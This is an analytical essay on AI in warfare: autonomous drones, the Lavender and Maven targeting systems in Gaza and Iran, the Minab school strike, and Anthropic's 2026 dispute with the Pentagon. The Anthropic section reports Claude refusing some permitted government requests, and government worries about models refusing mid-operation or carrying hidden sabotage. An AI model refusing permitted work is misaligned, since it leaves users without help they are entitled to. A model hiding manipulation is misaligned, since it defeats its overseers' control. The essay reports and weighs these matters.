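One objection is that artillery shells and bombs don't consider their victims either. Asaro and Heyns can answer that the gunner did, or should have. But someone also decided to launch the drone, so the argument depends on how specific the human decision has to be. If it is enough to decide that everyone in a certain wood is an enemy soldier, a self-targeting drone could meet the standard, but if a person has to consider each victim, much ordinary shelling would fail it too. Asaro and Heyns need a standard between these two, and it is hard to define one without assuming from the start that robots fail it.

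The test near Chasiv Yar fits the argument best. According to the manufacturer, two men died because they were in the path of machines set to attack whatever they found, and no one had decided to attack them in particular. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia fit it less well, because even a perfectly attentive pilot would not have made that attack any better. The victims died because an army attacked a petrol station in a city, and apparently neither a person nor a machine picked them out.

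In the Libya case, the phrase "hunted down" is disturbing because it suggests a machine pursuing men who are running away. If it turned out that crews watching video screens had carried out all the strikes, the dignity argument would no longer apply, although the soldiers would have gone through the same thing. This doesn't refute the argument, which concerns how the attacker treats the victim rather than what the victim feels, but it does suggest that some of the horror at the story was about drones in general. A pilot who follows a frightened soldier across a field on video is paying attention to him, but that attention doesn't obviously make the soldier's death more dignified.

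### Arkin's reply

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, started from how badly people behave in war. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Fear, anger and exhaustion explain part of this, and a robot has none of them. A robot also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire while the target is in doubt.

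Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check every attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He didn't expect robots to be perfect, but he argued that they could one day do better than soldiers in some well-defined situations, and that it would then be wrong not to use them. He also supported a moratorium until they could.

Terminal guidance gives his argument modest support, because a drone that stays locked on to the tank its pilot chose is less likely to hit something else when the link fails. Some experts Kramer mentions go further and say weapons should have AI, since an ordinary shell can't detect what it is about to hit.

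None of the accounts of drones that supposedly chose their own targets describes anything like an ethical governor. The Molniya's software reportedly looked for propane tanks, and the quadcopters' instructions were to destroy everything, with no exception for soldiers who were surrendering. The Libya report doesn't show that the Kargu-2 could recognise surrender either, which matters because its supposed targets were retreating soldiers who might have tried to surrender.

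Arkin could fairly reply that he was describing what engineers could build, and that these are cheap weapons built in a hurry. But armies in Ukraine have adopted AI because it defeats jamming and protects pilots, who have become prime targets. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the choice as one between ethics and national survival. These motives give an army no reason to spend money on restraint, and an army that wants to hit petrol stations would also write the governor's rules.

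Arkin's comparison is also dated because he had in mind a frightened infantryman who shoots first. A drone pilot is usually kilometres from the target and can often watch it before deciding, so piloted drones already offer much of the benefit Arkin expected from robots. Supporting his claim now would require evidence that self-targeting drones kill fewer civilians than piloted drones in the same conditions. The published figures from Ukraine count launches and hits but don't show who was hit.

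## Software that proposes targets in Gaza and Iran

In some of the most criticised airstrikes of recent years, software produced a list of people or places, and an officer decided which of them to attack. Such decision-support systems do not fire weapons, and they fall outside almost every definition of an autonomous weapon. Israel has reportedly used several of them in Gaza since October 2023, and the United States used one in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

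### From data to a strike

Some of these programs rate people and others look for objects, but the process is similar.

1. The army collects data, such as phone records, drone video, satellite images and radar signals.
2. Software searches the data for a pattern. A program that rates people compares each person with known fighters and gives a score. A program that looks for objects marks anything in an image that resembles, say, a missile launcher.
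3. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target, or the software ranks the objects by importance.
4. An analyst looks at each entry and accepts or rejects it.
5. Staff, with more software, work out where the target is, which weapon could reach it and how many civilians are nearby. A commander approves the strike.
6. A pilot or missile crew carries it out, and images of the damage go back into the system.

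People choose the examples the software learns from and set the cut-off score, though most of the debate is about the analyst and the commander. Lowering the cut-off can add thousands of names at once, and the officer who lowers it may never look at any of them.

### What six Israeli officers described

For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people, or 1.6 percent of the population.

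Lavender learned from data about known members and looked for the same features in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, lists features that could raise a person's rating in such a program, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing a phone every few months and moving house often. The last two must have become much less informative once Israel told more than a million people to leave northern Gaza.

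Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks Lavender probably uses "positive unlabeled learning", a technique for data in which some people are labelled as militants and everyone else is unlabelled. A program trained this way can learn what the labelled people have in common, but it has no confirmed civilians to learn from, so its makers can't tell from the training data alone how often it mistakes a civilian for a militant.

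Intelligence staff have to check Lavender's names by hand, and according to the officers, they did so once, on a random sample of several hundred. They judged 90 percent correct. About two weeks into the war, the army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the program had picked someone.

The only remaining check of a suspected junior militant's identity was to make sure that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Listening for a male voice wouldn't catch most of Lavender's mistakes, which he said arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

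The 90 percent figure came from a sample drawn at one cut-off, so it is a poor guide to the error rate at a lower one. B. said that officers lowered the cut-off on days when they ran out of targets, and that Lavender then started to mark police officers and civil defence workers. It is unclear what counted as an error, because Abraham describes the sample as testing "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's civil administration. According to another source, the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry.

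Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's home, and aircraft then bombed the house, usually at night. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. "The Gospel" listed buildings instead of people. In December 2023, after Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, the army said the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

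### The army's answer

The Israeli military rejected most of this in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike. The statement denied that the army has any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, or that it uses AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one.

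That last denial is hard to believe. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 gave a lecture on a tool that used machine learning "for finding new terrorists", and said the unit had first used it in 2021. His slides show a program that learns from known militants and ranks other Palestinians by how similar they are. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. But the lecturer said people make the final decisions, which supports the rest of the army's account.

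The army cites its directives on how carefully officers had to check the names, while the six officers describe how they checked them in practice. Both accounts could be true if officers ignored the directives, though the officers say the army had told them that no further check was necessary. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't settle the matter without access to the systems, but finds that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

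The officers' testimony is good evidence that Lavender contributed to civilian deaths, because the officers describe their own work and several agree on the main points. It doesn't show how many deaths Lavender contributed to, or which ones. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used any of these tools.

### A thousand names at 20 seconds each

Suppose a program lists 1,000 people as militants and is wrong about 10 percent of them. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name finishes in just over five and a half hours. The value of his review depends on how many of the 100 wrong names he recognises.

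If he checks only that each target is a man, he can remove only the women. If five of the wrong names belong to women, removing them leaves 995 names, of which 95 are still wrong. The table compares this check with slower ones, using invented figures for how many names each would remove.

| Check on each name | Total working time | Wrong names left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
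| 20 seconds; removes 5 wrong names | 5.6 hours | 95 of 995 | 9.5% |
| 30 minutes; removes half of the wrong names and 5% of the right ones | 500 hours | 50 of 905 | 5.5% |
| 4 hours; removes 90% of the wrong names and 5% of the right ones | 4,000 hours | 10 of 865 | 1.2% |

Fifty analysts working eight hours a day would need more than a year to give 37,000 names the most thorough check. The commander of Unit 8200 was referring to this problem when he called people a "bottleneck" in producing targets.

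When an officer approves a strike after 20 seconds, a person has authorised it and can be held responsible. The officer has also more or less confirmed that the target is a man, but nobody may have had any reason beyond the score to think he was a militant. More time would help only if the officer had other evidence to check, which the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado did not. Ten minutes with the phone data that produced the score might reveal very little, but a quick look at a separate report that the phone had changed hands could be enough to cast doubt on the target.

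Most civilian deaths in this example would come from strikes on correctly identified militants. One of Abraham's sources described a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If everyone in 1,000 such houses died, 9,000 civilians would die in the 900 houses with a correctly identified militant, and 1,100 would die in the 100 houses bombed by mistake. Flawless software would therefore prevent about 11 percent of the civilian deaths, while a stricter limit on harm to bystanders could prevent most of them. Software still increases the total, because an army investigating each junior militant by hand would have had far fewer houses to bomb.

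### Maven in the war with Iran

The American program, the Maven Smart System, both proposes targets and lets users order strikes on them. Built by the data company Palantir, it grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target on the user's screen. The user can select the target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike.

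The software makes targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people on targeting matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Maven correctly identified objects only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since then, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in Iran when Al-Monitor (2026) covered the subject in April.

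Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said on 11 March that AI tools helped his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. More than 1,000 were struck in the first 24 hours, ten times the number CSIS thinks was possible before Maven.

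That is one target every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't measure the time available to review each one, because many teams worked at once and analysts had prepared some of the targets years before.

The role of language models is less certain. Maven's users had access to Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which later fell out with the Pentagon over the terms of Claude's use. Language models can summarise documents, answer questions about data in ordinary language and suggest courses of action. The Washington Post, as relayed by The Decoder, reported that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. But according to The New York Times (2026), Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts could be true if Claude helped find and sort the information that Maven used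 to suggest targets. Neither account supports the popular claim that Claude picked the 1,000 targets of the first day.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians there. It had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

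The school stood on land that had once been part of the base. Walls had separated it from the base for years, and it had its own entrance. Satellite images showed a playground, but the American targeting database still listed the site as military.

Many people immediately blamed AI, but officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and attributed it to "human error in wartime". Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. He wrote that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the US military has compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search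 could have turned up the school.

Later reports described a larger role for software. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's September report on the findings of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Officials familiar with the inquiry cited old intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Some analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but their observations never reached the main database. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

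These accounts are fairly consistent. People failed to correct a record, the software passed the error on, and whoever approved the strike didn't catch it. If Bloomberg's officials are right, Maven was a step in the process that led to the deaths, but nothing suggests that a program analyzed the school and misidentified it as a barracks. A slower campaign using the same database might also have hit the building, though the people running it would have had more time to notice the playground.

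The targeting software may have given a warning. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. More AI checks make sense if the failure was an outdated record, since software is good at comparing old and new satellite images, but they will help less if officers were already ignoring the software's alerts.

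Claims that AI caused other civilian deaths in Iran rest mainly on timing. The White House said that all 13,000 targets were legitimate, while news organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings. Critics inferred that the military had relied too much on AI. They may be right, but Klare identifies no other strike in which software contributed to a mistake, and large air campaigns conducted without AI have also destroyed civilian buildings.

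The inquiry could settle more of this. On 15 October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November midterm elections. It was still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but that doesn't show what the person knew or how long they looked.

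### Should new rules cover this software?

Campaigners for new rules accept that a person approves each strike. Human Rights Watch still thinks the Israeli tools raise problems similar to those of autonomous weapons, because nobody can check how the programs reach their results and because they seem so accurate and unbiased that people may trust them too much. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, worries that approval could become "a mere formality". If it does, a definition based on human intervention would separate autonomous weapons from target lists produced by software, even though people would have equally little influence over whom the army kills.

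Governments reply that a person still decides and answers for the decision. In June a Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The Israeli army takes the same position when it insists that an analyst examine targets independently. Supporters of the software add that people aren't obviously better judges. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and every officer he worked with had lost someone on 7 October. Software can also combine far more information than an analyst, which might have saved the school in Minab.

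Existing law forbids the worst practices. Checking only that someone is male can hardly satisfy the duty to verify a target when more evidence is available. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence in Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions. That judgement would be the same if no AI had been involved.

The gap is in what happens before the attack, because the Pentagon's testing rules for weapons don't seem to cover a program that only recommends targets. One remedy is to define the whole chain of software as a weapon, as CSIS has proposed for systems that act without a person. Another is to write rules for the approval itself. The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, imagines a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI has recommended with a "confidence" of 0.94. It finds no published Australian standard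 for that moment, and suggests several:

- The operator states the confidence score, the model and the source of the data aloud, and the commander acknowledges each.
- A legal officer asks whether the evidence would identify a lawful target without the AI.
- A second person must agree to strikes that carry a high risk to civilians.
- The unit records which model it used and what it checked, and reviews the strike afterwards.

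The legal officer's question would have stopped most of the approvals that B. described. It might not have saved the school, because the old database identified a military target without any AI. To protect the school, a rule would have to require both recent and independent evidence.

Rules for approving targets have an advantage over rules for AI because they would apply whatever an army calls its software. Israel describes Lavender as a database, and a treaty on "AI targeting systems" would give other governments a reason to describe their software the same way. A definition broad enough to prevent this might cover ordinary maps and spreadsheets, and governments could reasonably object to that.

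Such rules would slow armies down. An army that spent half an hour checking every name would attack fewer targets, and some real militants or missile launchers would get away. CSIS argues that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", which could be true where the software only saves analysts time on gathering data. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that gathering data once took up 97 percent of analysts' time. If armies used the hours they save to check targets, approval would be a more meaningful check than it was before, but the officers in Abraham's account used them to produce more targets.

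## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the US military would phase out Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had refused to let the Pentagon use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company was trying to set by contract the kind of limit that governments work out in the Pentagon's directive and the Geneva talks. Two federal courts have since issued conflicting rulings on the government's response.

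### What Anthropic accepted and refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

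That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the work Claude was already doing for the military, and did not object to any of it. He also called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy.

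He gave different reasons for his two refusals. He rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and complained that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to use AI only lawfully would not have prevented such surveillance.

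He didn't reject fully autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most capable AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

### The argument from unreliability

A language model can give answers its developers didn't want, which is one form of misalignment, or repeat mistakes from its training data. Neither side disputed in court that models can fail in these ways, or that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. An analyst may notice an error in a model's draft of an intelligence summary before anyone acts on it, but nobody gets that chance if the model also fires the weapon. Amodei also said that fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to show the judgement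 of professional troops, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today".

The reason Amodei gave would no longer apply if a future model made fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same situations and someone had built the guardrails. Stop Killer Robots would still object, and the dignity argument that Asaro and Heyns made would still apply. Amodei's position is close to Arkin's support for a moratorium.

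The statement includes no error rate and doesn't specify what level of reliability would be enough. No weapon is perfect, and tired pilots also make mistakes. Without a standard, outsiders can't easily judge whether the claim was true in February or whether it still holds for newer models.

Besides reliability, Anthropic probably had concerns that better models would not remove. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on AI in surveillance and weapons to prevent abuses of power within democracies. The company also told the District Court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

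The Pentagon could answer that its directive already deals with reliability, since a weapon that relied on Claude would have to pass tests and reviews before it reached the troops. Anthropic could reply that a maker often knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does, and that the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews. But the Pentagon's tests would show how Claude behaves in a particular weapon, and Anthropic may have no way to learn that itself.

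### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that law and elected leaders set limits on the military, and that a supplier that adds its own limits gets a say in operations that no voter gave it. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include permission for "any lawful use". AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a company can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

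Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave an example of such a veto. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the military it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If they did say that, it was a bad idea, because a commander under missile attack may have only seconds to react. Amodei denied wanting any such role. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". A general exclusion agreed in advance is less intrusive than a phone call during a battle, but it can still determine which operations are possible.

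Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns with a software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities or the operation itself. Before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection.

Claude's refusals were a separate problem from the contract terms, which bind the people who use it. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution and to refuse some tasks, such as making biological weapons. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. A military that depends on a model for planning has good reason to worry that the model might refuse halfway through a campaign.

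The incident that the government kept citing is less alarming. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. The military instead uses Claude Gov, a version for national security work whose monitoring can't intervene in what the model does.

A Justice Department lawyer told the appeals court that Anthropic "has the technical capability to intervene", according to Law & Crime. But in the California case the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the District Court treated this as conceding the point.

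The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a model before delivery. According to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), its lawyers said in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. The Pentagon does test each Claude model on the kinds of tasks it plans to use it for. Tests can't cover every situation, so an unexpected refusal remains possible, but the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

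The Pentagon worried that Claude was too unpredictable to count on in a war. Amodei had a similar worry about letting it control a weapon.

### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory because they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

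Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, which helps explain why its staff still had access to Claude during the war with Iran.

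Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March, under two different laws. But the two sides kept negotiating, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close".

### Why two courts could disagree

Anthropic challenged the two labels in different courts because disputes under one of the laws go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco.

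| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act, passed in 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures at issue | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the label under section 3252 | The label under the 2018 act |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
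| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the measures | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2 to 1 |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as a law against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and found that it doesn't cover a company that openly states which terms it won't sign. She also found that Hegseth had not explained, as the law requires, why milder measures would not work. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude instead, and as MeriTalk reported, her ruling leaves it free to choose another supplier.

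When Lin first suspended the measures in March, Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The D.C. Circuit, however, declined in April to suspend the label under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

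The D.C. Circuit could uphold the label without treating Anthropic as an adversary because the 2018 act covers any person who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed such a risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and making military operations fail. The majority left it to the president and the secretary to balance such risks, according to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

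It is less clear that a restriction the supplier has announced counts as manipulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the act did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide whether the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind.

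The two courts disagreed about free speech because they interpreted the same events differently, not because the laws differed. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and it acted only when Anthropic rejected the term. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon hadn't treated Anthropic's limits as a security risk in the two years they had been in place. The only analysis behind the label she reviewed was a four-page memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

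Katsas is probably right that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had signed. But Lin has strong evidence that the government went further than a failed negotiation required. Banning contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military does not protect a weapon system, and the government did not defend that ban in court. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure, so its decision does not support the ban.

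### Since the rulings

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

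Unless the full court intervenes, the label under the 2018 act bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors, but the government is expected to challenge it.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, but its published terms enforce them differently. The terms permit all lawful purposes but bar the Pentagon from letting the model independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and would keep its own safety checks.

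OpenAI's weapons clause relies on existing rules for its limits, so it restricts the Pentagon less than it might seem to. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. An autonomous weapon that passed the senior reviews might therefore satisfy OpenAI's clause, whereas Anthropic's terms would have barred the use of Claude in it. The cloud rule prevents a model from guiding a missile that has lost its network link, but a model in a data centre could still command drones over a network.

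In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone and wrote that it did not reflect his considered views. The arrangements may be more substantial than he suggested, but if OpenAI's checks can block a request, they raise the same problem for the Pentagon as Claude's refusals did.

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Some employees of OpenAI and Google did share them and, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Hegseth's January order applies to every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon, so any supplier that wants to limit how its AI is used has to fit that limit within "any lawful use", as OpenAI tried to do.

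### What "fully autonomous" covers

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Anthropic's terms forbid the hypothetical case described by the D.C. Circuit, in which Claude would identify a military target, decide that it meets the criteria for an attack, and launch the strike. They allow Claude to summarise intelligence for officers who plan strikes, since Amodei lists operational planning as an accepted use. They also seem to have permitted Claude's reported role in Iran, even if Claude helped Maven suggest and rank targets, as long as an officer approved each strike.

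Other cases are harder to classify. If Claude ran an air-defence battery with a person on the loop, the battery would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive, but perhaps not a *fully* autonomous one in Amodei's sense. If a commander ordered Claude to destroy a tank formation, and Claude chose the tanks and sent the drones, the Pentagon might argue that the order put a human in the loop. Anthropic would probably disagree, because no person selected the individual targets.

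The argument from unreliability also applies to some of the uses Anthropic permits. If officers approved Claude's proposed targets as hastily as B. approved Lavender's, Claude's errors could kill people without anyone breaking the contract. Anthropic would probably not find out, because it can't see the military's prompts. To guard against this, its terms would have to cover how officers check each target. That would involve the company far more deeply in military operations, something the Pentagon accused it of seeking and Amodei said it did not want.

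## The film Slaughterbots and the fear of cheap mass killing

*Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film from November 2017, is about fully autonomous weapons that work, whereas Amodei objected to such weapons because today's AI is too unreliable for them. In the film, the head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a drone that fits in his hand, recognises faces and kills with a small explosive charge. He claims that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and student activists.

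Stuart Russell had the idea for the film, and the Future of Life Institute paid for it. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that he wanted to show that autonomous weapons turn into weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". A senior US defence official had assured him that they would not take over the world like Skynet, but he had never worried about that. When he presented the film at the Geneva talks, the Russian ambassador angrily replied that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

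### The open letter of 2015

Russell had already tried a more conventional approach, an open letter that he and Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, announced at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by then. Eventually 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed, according to *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Russell, 2022).

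Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories predicted that an arms race would make these weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because armies could build them without the rare materials that nuclear weapons require. They wrote that the weapons would be ideal for assassination, subduing populations and killing a particular ethnic group.

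Earlier campaigners had mostly warned of accidents, such as a robot shooting a child with a toy gun. Russell came to think this was a strategic mistake, because better software could reduce such accidents and governments could then present the weapons as humane. He also thought that Arkin, in arguing for robots by comparing them with soldiers, assumed the robots would fight in the same places and against the same people. Russell compared this to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they had once used spears.

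### From soldiers to money

Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, points out that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them. The rest of his argument, which the film dramatises, goes roughly like this:

1. Someone has to aim each rifle or fly each piloted drone, so the number of people available limits how many attacks can happen at once.
2. An autonomous weapon needs no one to guide it, and the same few people can send out ten or ten thousand.
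3. The limit on killing is then the number of weapons, which depends on money and factories.
4. The parts are cheap and have civilian uses, so the weapons will spread as rifles did.
5. Software can select victims by face, age or apparent ethnicity, so a small group could kill thousands of chosen people.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is a prediction about governments and markets, and the fifth depends on how well the software works outside a laboratory. Russell accepts that autonomy adds little in small attacks, since anyone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, but it matters when the number of drones reaches tens of thousands.

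### The arithmetic

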